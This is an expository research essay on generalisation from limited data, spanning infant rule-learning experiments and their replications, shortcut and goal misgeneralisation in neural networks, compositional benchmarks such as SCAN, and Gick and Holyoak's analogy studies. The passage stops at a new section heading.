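In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of artificial speech to seven-month-old infants. Some infants heard three-syllable "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti". An infant might learn the pattern, or only which syllables tend to follow which. Either would help with more sentences made from the same syllables, so the researchers tested the infants on sentences made from new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", where knowing what usually follows "ga" would not help.

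During the test a light flashed beside a loudspeaker, and a sentence repeated until 15 seconds had passed or the infant looked away for two seconds. The researchers expected infants who had learned the pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it. They ran three experiments with 16 infants each, and each experiment ruled out another explanation.

| Patterns compared | Explanation removed | Looking time, same pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
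|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | Which syllable follows which | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with different syllables | Sequences of sound features | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | Whether any syllable repeats immediately | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment was necessary because some training sentences in the first happened to go from a voiced consonant to an unvoiced one and back, as did the ABA test sentences. The third was necessary because ABB sentences contain a doubled syllable, such as "ti ti", and ABA sentences don't, so an infant could have noticed only the doubling.

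Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third", which apply to any syllable. They had also tested a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, but it failed on the new syllables. In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema describe the later, broader claim that every neural network without symbolic operations has this limitation.

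Critics soon found explanations that the three experiments had not ruled out. If some syllables were louder than others, an ABB sentence might go loud, soft, soft in both training and test, and an infant could learn that sequence without noticing that a syllable repeats. Or the infant's hearing might detect whether each syllable matches the one before. AAB would then become "same, different" and ABB "different, same", and the infant would only need to learn which sequence was common. On this second account the infants did generalise to new syllables, and the disagreement is about how they did it.

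Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to sort sentences by pattern, and it correctly sorted sentences made of new syllables. Marcus objected that the rule was in the feedback, since the program that trained the network checked whether two syllables were equal. Seidenberg and Elman replied in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999) that feedback sets a task but does not determine how the network does it. In the same issue, Christiansen and Curtin used a network that had already learned to divide speech into words. They found that a flat boundary could separate its internal states for the two kinds of test sentence. Marcus pointed out that there were only four different test sentences, while the boundary could be drawn in 80 dimensions. This objection is strong, because in three or more dimensions a flat boundary can divide almost any four points in any way. The network also divided sentences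 with one pattern into words slightly better than sentences with the other, 80% against 75%, but nobody had shown that this difference was more than chance.

Two years later, Shultz and Bale's *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences* (2001) reproduced the infants' results with a network that had no explicit rules or variables. This shows that the results don't require such rules, though the infants might still have used them.

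The infant result has not replicated well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllables and procedure. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds when the pattern was the same and 6.60 seconds when it was different. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds, which excludes the 1.75-second difference in the original second experiment. Dutch infants may have found the synthetic English syllables unfamiliar, and two of the laboratories had technical faults.

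A much larger study makes these explanations less likely. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months at 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence that there was no overall effect, and no evidence of rule learning in 30 of the 31 samples. *Brief Report* describes a follow-up in which 86 of these infants took the test twice, six months apart, and showed no sign of rule learning either time.

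These studies are good evidence that infants don't reliably look longer at a new pattern in this task, but weaker evidence that infants can't learn the pattern, because looking time measures a preference. Infants in some related experiments have looked longer at the familiar pattern, and a group with mixed preferences could show no average difference. In *Simple rule learning is not simple*, Geambasu (2018) found that infants preferred sentences with an immediate repetition whichever pattern they had heard first, but the 96 infants in the later study did not.

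### Rules and remembered examples

Adults can answer directly, so researchers can look at a whole pattern of answers instead of one preference. People who learn to sort objects into two categories might find a rule, or they might remember the examples and put each new object with the ones it most resembles. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people remember examples, and at least 30 studies have since used one of their designs.

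Each object in the design has four features, such as colour and size, and each feature has two possible values, written as 1 and 0. People learn nine objects:

- **Category A:** 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- **Category B:** 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The first feature alone sorts seven of the nine objects correctly, and so does the third. A person can therefore get all nine right by using one of these features and memorising the two exceptions, or by memorising all nine. Accuracy on the nine can't show which method the person used, but their answers on four new objects can.

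| New object | Rule using the first feature | Rule using the third feature | Remembered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | A | B | A |
| 1000 | A | B | B |
| 0010 | B | A | B |
| 0011 | B | A | A |

The last column comes from a calculation. Two objects that differ on *m* features have similarity *s*^*m*, where *s* is a number between 0 and 1. The chance of answering A is the new object's total similarity to the A examples, divided by its total similarity to all nine:

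$$P(A) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} s^{m_i}}{\sum_{i \in A} s^{m_i} + \sum_{j \in B} s^{m_j}}$$

With *s* = 0.2, the object 1001 has a total similarity of 0.46 to category A and 0.28 to category B, so the chance of choosing A is 62%. The totals for 1000 are 0.32 and 0.45, so the chance is 42%. The figures for 0011 are the same as for 1001, and those for 0010 are the same as for 1000. In Medin and Schaffer's experiment with geometric shapes, people put 1001 and 0011 in category A about 60% of the time, and 1000 and 0010 about a third of the time, much as the theory predicts.

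If half the group had used the first feature and half the third, all four averages would have been 50%. But a mixture of people who used rules and people who memorised examples could produce averages close to the observed ones, so it is better to look at each person's answers. Johansen and Palmeri did this in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002), testing the same people at several stages of training. Early on, many people's answers matched one of the single-feature rules. With more practice, the pattern expected from memorising examples became more common, so a test given only at the end would have missed the earlier use of rules.

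The design also makes memorising unusually attractive, because there are only nine objects and no simple rule covers them all. So its results are poor evidence about how people learn categories with thousands of members, such as "dog".

### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, an object with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur. A network that recognises cats by outline and one that recognises them by fur can therefore get the same score on ImageNet. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, making images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the networks could already recognise each object and each texture separately.

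When people gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22% of the time. In a modified version of ImageNet, every picture was repainted in the style of a random painting, so texture no longer indicated the class. A network of the same design trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training data, where texture was a reliable clue.

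Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on a feature that is enough for the usual test but not for the wider task. The finding was about the networks of its time, but Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that a far larger network chose the shape 87% of the time.

### Models with equal scores

Geirhos and colleagues began with two rules in mind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how much models can differ without anyone intending it. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

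One of their examples is an epidemic. Suppose each infected person at first infects β others a day, and a share γ of infected people recover each day. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − γ a day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 and when β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, so both pairs of values fit data from the first weeks equally well. But in the standard model, about 9% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and 30% with the second.

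Something similar happens when researchers train one network repeatedly and change only the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 points on the ordinary test and about 2.4 points on pixelated images. They found comparable differences in other tasks, including detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, where copies with similar scores on the ordinary test performed differently on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

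These stress tests show that the copies learned different things, but not what each one learned. A network that does badly on blocky images might depend on fine texture, sharp edges or some feature that nobody has named.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a computer game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play it and rewarded the program for getting the coin. Each level had a different layout, but the coin was always at the end. The rules "get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earned the same reward on every training level, and would have on any new level made in the same way.

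The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. A drop in score alone wouldn't distinguish this from a program that had become clumsy, but the researchers could tell the difference by watching where the program went.

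Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the program much less likely to run past it. Adding a small number of cases on which the two rules disagree can therefore help in training, if somebody knows to include them.

### Two curves that agree up to a point

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, which also contains the stain-colour experiment on Camelyon17, analyses the problem mathematically. One of its examples compares the sine wave with a polynomial:

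$$\sin(x) \quad\text{and}\quad x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The researchers trained two identical networks to predict the sine of *x* between −π and π. One received *x*, and the other received sin *x* and cos *x*. Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second network had a large advantage because one of its inputs was already the right answer, but the two networks' scores within the training range did not reflect it. The same effect appeared in TabPFN, a large model that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tables of numbers. Its error outside the range fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received the sine and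 cosine, with no change to the model itself.

When the data are noisy, there is a limit on how well any method can choose between two such curves. Suppose that they differ by ε on average over the training range (as a root mean square), that the noise has standard deviation σ, and that there are *n* data points. For at least one of the two curves, the chance of identifying it correctly is no more than

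$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 points, that is 62%, not much better than tossing a coin. With 100,000 points the limit rises to 99.9% and hardly matters.

Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between candidates, repeatedly holds out part of the training data. It can fail even when there is little noise. In 300 trials where the true curve was a sine, researchers compared four ways of presenting *x* to a model. Cross-validation chose the sine and cosine in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. Testing each option on a narrow strip just outside the training range gave the right choice every time. The candidates start to disagree on that strip, as they do on the new syllables in the infant study. This test requires some data from outside the training range, and the right candidate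 has to be among the options.

In another experiment, a model whose wave frequency was off by 10% had a smaller error within the training range than a model with the correct frequency (0.004 versus 0.008). Outside that range, its error was about 30 times larger.

### Misleading cues in photographs

Models that answer questions about pictures have trained on so much varied material that nobody can list every spurious correlation in it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from mistakes. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 misleading cues, such as an open umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. They built it as follows:

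1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading cue could explain, and people checked its suggestions. This left 194 questions.
3. For each question they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

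The third step tests a guess about the cause with an experiment. The fourth step is less strict than it looks. With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that is 70% accurate on both kinds would show a difference that large by chance about one time in ten, and the researchers could look for such a difference in any of three models. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have passed by chance.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best scored 37.9% on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. That comparison exaggerates the models' weakness, because GPT-4o had already got every photograph wrong, and different models tend to fail on the same pictures. The best model scored 51.5% on the generated pictures with the cue, against 82.0% on ordinary questions. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the photographs from 16.1%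 to 41.9%, so some of its errors came from how it approached the question, not from an inability to identify the answer.

They then trained two models on generated pictures with some of the cues and tested them on photographs with other cues. One of them, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, improved from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training gave 64.8% on the misleading photographs and 74.5% on the ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and looking at the whole scene. But a model that had learned to avoid the most obvious answer would also do well on SpuriVerse, where that answer is wrong, and badly on ordinary questions, where it is usually right. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using pictures with a strong cue that happens to be correct.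 A model that looks at the whole scene should get these right, and a model that avoids the obvious answer should get them wrong.

### Rules that nobody listed

A conflict item can only distinguish between rules that predict different answers to it, and somebody has to think of those rules first. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the end of the level separates "get the coin" from "go to the end", but not "go to the end" from "keep moving right", because the end is always on the right.

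A test can compare two sensible rules when the program is using a third. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem, which suggested that it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 programs on a simplified version. They concluded that the programs found the object through a single colour channel, one of the red, green and blue values that make up the image. Which channel a program used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change its preference. The colour rule reasonably described the choice of the gem, but it would have been a poor way to predict what the program would do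 with an object of a third colour.

Conflict items are also strange, so a learner may treat them differently from ordinary ones. A person asked to name a picture of a cat with elephant skin has to guess what the question means. The repainted pictures differ from photographs in other ways too, and the percentages for shape and texture leave out every answer that matched neither. Photographs in which the cues disagree naturally, like the umbrella in the sun, avoid the strangeness of repainted pictures, but they are hard to find and often differ from ordinary photographs in several ways at once. If a model makes the same choice on repainted pictures and on these photographs, the choice is more likely to reflect how it handles ordinary cases.

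A model that follows a wrong rule may still make few errors in use. If two rules disagree on one case in 1,000 and one of them is always right, a model that always follows the other is still right on 99.9% of cases. Twenty test items on which the rules disagree could expose the wrong rule, but only a sample from the population can show how rare such cases are and whether all the errors affect the same group of people.

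## New combinations of familiar parts, tested on networks and on people

Someone who has just learned the verb "to photobomb" can immediately understand "photobomb twice". This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Researchers test it by keeping chosen combinations out of training and using them as test items. A learner with a general rule for "twice" will then answer every test item differently from a learner who remembers particular phrases.

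### The SCAN commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small language of movement commands. It has 13 words and six actions, and each command has exactly one correct output.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
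| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The word "after" reverses the order, so "walk after run" means RUN WALK. The grammar allows 34 basic phrases, such as "jump" and "walk around left". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

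Lake and Baroni tested recurrent neural networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write the actions one at a time. An answer counted as correct only if every action was right. They tried 180 designs and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table shows the scores of the design that did best overall, averaged over five runs.

| Split | Seen in training | Test | Score |
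|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.7% |
| Length | 16,990 commands with up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands with 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" only by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.0% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" only by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 0.08% |

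### How one design scored 99.7% and 0.08%

Two rules fit everything in the training set of the "jump" split: "do whatever comes before 'twice' two times" and "when 'twice' follows 'walk', 'run' or 'look', do that action two times". They differ only on commands like "jump twice", which are common in the test set but absent from training. In the random split, the training set contains "jump" in thousands of combinations, so a network can do well without the general rule. For example, one test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", and two long fragments of it each appeared 83 times in training. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right.

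The network had learned the word "jump", which made up about a tenth of its training. But its training contained no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, and its internal representation of "jump" was unlike those of the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", while the closest command to "jump" scored 0.15.

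"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left". The network had therefore been trained to produce the action in longer sequences, even though it had never seen the phrase in a longer command. It still made 45 errors in a typical run, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", which is hard to explain if it had learned what "and" means.

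Lake and Baroni also added some of the longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight added, the design that had done best on this split scored 38.3% on the remaining commands, and with 32 it scored 88.4%. These networks did generalise, but they needed many more examples than a person, who would probably need only one.

The length split tests both longer outputs and new combinations of words. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so the training set contains no phrase of that form, but about 80% of the test commands contain one. A network could fail these commands because the output is long or because it never saw "around" combined with "thrice" in training, and the score does not show which.

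*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), by other researchers, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), SCAN's creators and a colleague tried splits in which every word is familiar from longer commands and only an arrangement such as "jump around right" is new. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

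### People and invented words

Lake and Baroni assumed that people would find "jump twice" easy, but they had not tested anyone. People also already know what "twice" means. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, therefore made up a language of seven words whose meanings are rows of coloured circles. Four of the words name colours. The other three do something to the words around them:

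| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red red red |
| blicket | Puts the first colour on both sides of the second | "wif blicket dax" is green red green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after | "dax kiki lug" is blue red |

The participants saw 14 examples in all, with only two at first for each of these three words. Like "jump" in SCAN, the colour word "zup" appeared only by itself in the examples but was in every test item. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them.

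Thirty people took part online, and the researchers excluded five for failing attention checks. They also dropped answers from any stage where a participant failed to reproduce the examples. The remaining participants got 84.3% right on items with a single function word and 76.0% on items that combined several. On the longest items, which needed more steps than any example, they got 72.5%. Without any exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never averaged more than 2.5%, though they started with no knowledge of any language.

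The mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of errors, people gave each word one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. In 23.3% of errors on items with "kiki", they kept the original order instead of swapping it.

A second experiment tested for such habits using examples that left the answer open. When "dax" meant red and the only circles available were red and blue, 18 of 22 people chose a single blue circle for "zup", assuming that a new word has a new meaning. Some of people's success may therefore come from expectations that happen to suit this language. A language that violated those expectations would probably be harder.

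### Training on many small languages

If people bring useful habits to the task, a network might be able to acquire similar ones through practice. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature*, tested this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training on many small learning tasks so that the network gets better at learning a new one. The procedure was as follows:

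1. Generate 100,000 small languages, each with four colour words and three function words whose effects a program chooses at random.
2. For each language, give the network 14 solved examples and a new instruction, all as one long input.
3. Compare its answer with a target answer and adjust the network.
4. After training, freeze the network and give it the examples and test items that people had seen. Training had never included this language.

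The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. The human results came from the 2019 experiment.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all items | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct, items with longer outputs than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Word-for-word translations, share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Failure to swap, share of errors on "kiki" items | 23.3% | 13.8% |

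The similarity between 80.7% and 82.4% is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had replaced a fifth of the target answers in training with the kinds of mistake people make, in order to match human accuracy. The network's percentages also come from sampling its answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When the best of ten trained networks always gave its most probable answer, it got every item right, which is better evidence that it had worked out the new language. A transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none right in any of ten runs.

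### Did the training supply the skill?

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) object in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the network, unlike people, had trained on the same task and class of languages used in the test. The exact language was new to the network, but its words and kinds of rule were not.

Lake and Baroni had accepted part of this in 2023. They wrote that practising on thousands of artificial grammars does not realistically describe childhood, but that children may still sharpen the same skill through experience. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and mathematics takes years of schooling. They also said their method works only when a new task resembles the training tasks. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), by Irie and Lake, develops this into a general proposal.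 The reply answers the objection if the question is whether an ordinary network can acquire this skill. The experiment did not test whether people acquire it in a similar way.

The dispute is also partly about what a theory of the mind should explain. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They argued that a theory should explain why these two abilities always go together, and that neural networks gave no reason to expect them to. Lake and Baroni said they had met this challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave this way. A test score can show that a particular network behaves this way, but not that all networks of its kind must.

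They also found failures in the behaviour itself. They tested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, using 100 new items in the same language as the human experiment. For each item they tried every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 items, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it got "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" right only 46% of the time. At Lake's suggestion they shuffled the examples, which raised this to 64%. The order of the examples and the choice of colours should not matter to a learner that knows the rules. With the original order, however, the score ranged from 16% when the new word meant yellow to 62% when it meant green.

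What the network could learn also depended on the range of rules in its training. It could learn a word that repeats a colour two to eight times, but not one that repeats it nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had been trained on both shorter and longer rules.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, checked how new the languages in the 2023 validation set were. They ignored the particular words and compared the forms of the three function rules, such as whether a rule takes one argument or two. Of the 200 languages, 178 had a combination of forms that also occurred in training, and only one had a form that was absent from training. A high score on this set therefore mostly shows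 that the network can attach new words to familiar patterns.

### Training details and the choice of validation data

A low score on a compositional test can also result from ordinary training choices. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) re-examined five benchmarks on which transformers had seemed to fail. One was COGS, in which a model must produce a logical formula for the meaning of an English sentence, and the test sentences use words in grammatical roles they did not have in training. The published score was 35%.

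COGS used early stopping, which ends training once the score on a validation set stops improving. Its validation set was drawn from the same population as the training data, and any reasonable model soon gets almost everything in it right. Training therefore stopped while performance on the new combinations was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original program and changed nothing else, the score on those combinations rose to 65%. Other adjustments, including scaling the numbers that represent words and positions differently, brought it to 81%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 had lowered the score to 2.5%.

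The ordinary validation set did not reveal these differences. Models using three ways of scaling the numbers all scored 100% on it, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the new combinations. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend a separate validation set of new combinations, easier than those in the final test. Most of the benchmarks had no such set, so the researchers compared their own variants on the test itself. That may have inflated the 81% a little, but it can't explain most of the gain, since 30 of the 46 points came from turning off early stopping.

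They also found one cause of failure on long outputs. A standard transformer labels each item by its absolute position, and a network that has never written a 27th action tends to stop too early. Labelling items by their distance from one another largely fixed this. On a version of the SCAN length split with training outputs of up to 26 actions, combining this change with reusing the same layer raised the score from about 30% to 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, which leaves the "around … thrice" phrases out of training, the best score was only 20%. Better training also barely helped on the hardest splits of CFQ, a benchmark that turns questions into database queries, where the average rose from 19% to 20%.

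### Prompting large language models

Researchers could change a large language model's score without training it. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) has the model split each SCAN command into simpler ones before translating it. Eight examples show the model how to split commands, and 14 show it how to translate them. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains the steps for "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice" and finally "walk twice". Each answer is added to the prompt for the next step.

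This method scored 99.7% on SCAN, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model how to write out its reasoning but not how to split the command, scored 16%. The model could therefore translate the parts and put them together once the prompt had shown it how to divide the problem. It also did not have to write out long answers, because it used a short programming notation that a separate program expanded into the full list of actions.

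These scores are weaker evidence about new combinations than the original ones, because SCAN had been public for years and outsiders could not check whether the models had trained on it. Testing with newly generated languages reduces that problem. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 58% on the invented-word task in a preliminary test that Lake and Baroni ran for the *Nature* study. That test covered one old model and one way of prompting it, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

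Researchers have recently studied how many combinations a model must see in training before it can handle the rest. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations if training covered enough of the possibilities, and others in which such coverage was not enough. Willkomm and colleagues cite an example from *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies the *Nature* study's training method to visual puzzles. Removing the two-step combinations from training lowered accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) changes the feedback instead. It rewards a model for getting the whole output right, whereas most earlier methods corrected the model piece by piece.

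### What one split supports

A good score on one of these splits supports a claim about one defined kind of novelty, such as "networks trained this way can use a verb in longer commands after seeing it only by itself". The claim is valid only if the learner knew the parts and had not seen the combinations in training.

Researchers can check the first by testing the parts. The human experiment did this by dropping the answers of people who could not reproduce the examples. The second is easier to get wrong. The 2023 study also trained a network for SCAN's "jump" split, where it scored 99.78%. Lake and Baroni created many small tasks by randomly swapping the verbs and actions in the training commands. "Walk twice" could become "jump twice", with some other action as its meaning, so the network had practice with "jump" in longer commands. The score shows that the network could use a new meaning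 for the word, but not that it could combine a word it had only seen alone.

A failure on one split is weak evidence of a general inability. The same recurrent design scored 0.08% with "jump" and 90.0% with "turn left". The meta-learning method that scored 99.78% on the "jump" split scored zero on the length split. On COGS, much of the apparent inability came from stopping training too soon. Any one of these results, seen alone, could easily have misled a reader about what the networks could learn.

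A failure is stronger evidence when the experiment rules out simpler explanations. Willkomm and colleagues did this with two function words, one that swaps its neighbours and one that keeps them in order. They retrained the 2023 transformer and gave it instructions that used the swapping word, then the order-keeping word, then the swapping word again. It got none of them right. It reproduced every example it had been given, so it had not missed the information. It answered instructions of the same length perfectly when all three function words were the swapping word, so length was not the cause. When asked about the inner and outer parts of the instruction separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. One of the networks released with the *Nature* study showed the same pattern, so the failure was not limited to the retrained copy. These results are good evidence that these small networks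 could not reliably combine two rules they could each apply, but they do not show that the networks are less systematic than people, because nobody has yet given people the same instructions.

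## The radiation problem, and the difference a hint makes

The people who worked out that "fep" means "repeat three times" had the solved examples in front of them and knew they were supposed to use them. People are rarely told which of the things they know will help with a problem. An engineer may have learned something years ago, in another subject, that would solve today's problem, but she has to notice that it is relevant and then work out how to apply it. If she fails, that alone doesn't show which step went wrong. Around 1980, two psychologists at the University of Michigan separated the steps by giving some people a hint.

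### A tumour and a fortress

The radiation problem comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who published it in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue it passes through. A weak ray would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and both had prompting from the experimenter.

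Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with a similar structure for *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). A general needs his whole army to capture a fortress in the middle of a country, but every road is mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He therefore splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they all arrive at once. The general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. Using the solution of one problem to solve another with the same structure is called analogical transfer. Here, it is far transfer, because the two situations have little in common except how their parts are related.

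In their first three experiments, the researchers told everyone who had worked on the military problem that it might help with the medical one. The first experiment had four groups of ten people. All ten who read about the small groups suggested converging rays, and nobody in the group without a story did. Another group read a version in which the general finds a road without mines, and 70% of them suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus, compared with 20% of everyone else. The stories therefore affected which solution people proposed, and didn't simply make them more inventive.

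The second experiment used written booklets so that no experimenter could steer people towards the answer. Of the 50 students given no story, 8% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of the 47 who read about the fortress. Another 45 students read about a general who sends small groups of troops down the same roads, but to stage a parade, which doesn't match the doctor's purpose. Of these students, 49% found the solution, so a partly matching story helped, but less than one that matched more fully.

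### What happened without the hint

In the fourth experiment, Gick and Holyoak presented the stories as a memory test. Twenty-seven students memorised three stories and wrote down what they remembered. The fortress story came second, between one about wine merchants and one about twins who cheat in a race. After a short break, the students tried the radiation problem. The instructions for 12 of them said that one of the earlier stories might contain a hint, and the other 15 read the same instructions without that sentence.

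Of the 12 people given the hint, 11 solved the problem, compared with three of the 15 who weren't given it. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and the groups remembered the fortress story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 parts, on average).

In the fifth experiment, each person worked with only one story and tried to solve the problem both before and after the hint. One group recalled the fortress story and then tried the problem. Another tried the problem first, recalled the story, and tried again. A control group of ten followed the same steps as the second group, but with the story about the twins.

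| Situation | Experiment | Found the converging-rays solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | Second | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, no hint | Fourth | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story, no hint | Fifth, story before the problem | 41% of 17 |
| Fortress story, no hint | Fifth, story between two attempts | 35% of 20 |
| Fortress story and hint | Second | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story and hint | Fourth | 92% of 12 |
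| Fortress story and hint | Fifth, both groups, by the end | 76% of 37 |

Later accounts usually reduce these results to three round numbers. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* gives 10% without help, 30% after the story, and 75% to 92% with both the story and the hint. The first and last figures agree with the 1980 paper. None of its experiments produced 30%, although 17 of the 52 people (33%) in its three no-hint groups solved the problem. The round numbers also cover later experiments, and they obscure that no single experiment in the 1980 paper had large groups in all three conditions. The 8% comes from students tested in their psychology classes, and the no-hint figures come from paid volunteers.

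### Noticing and applying

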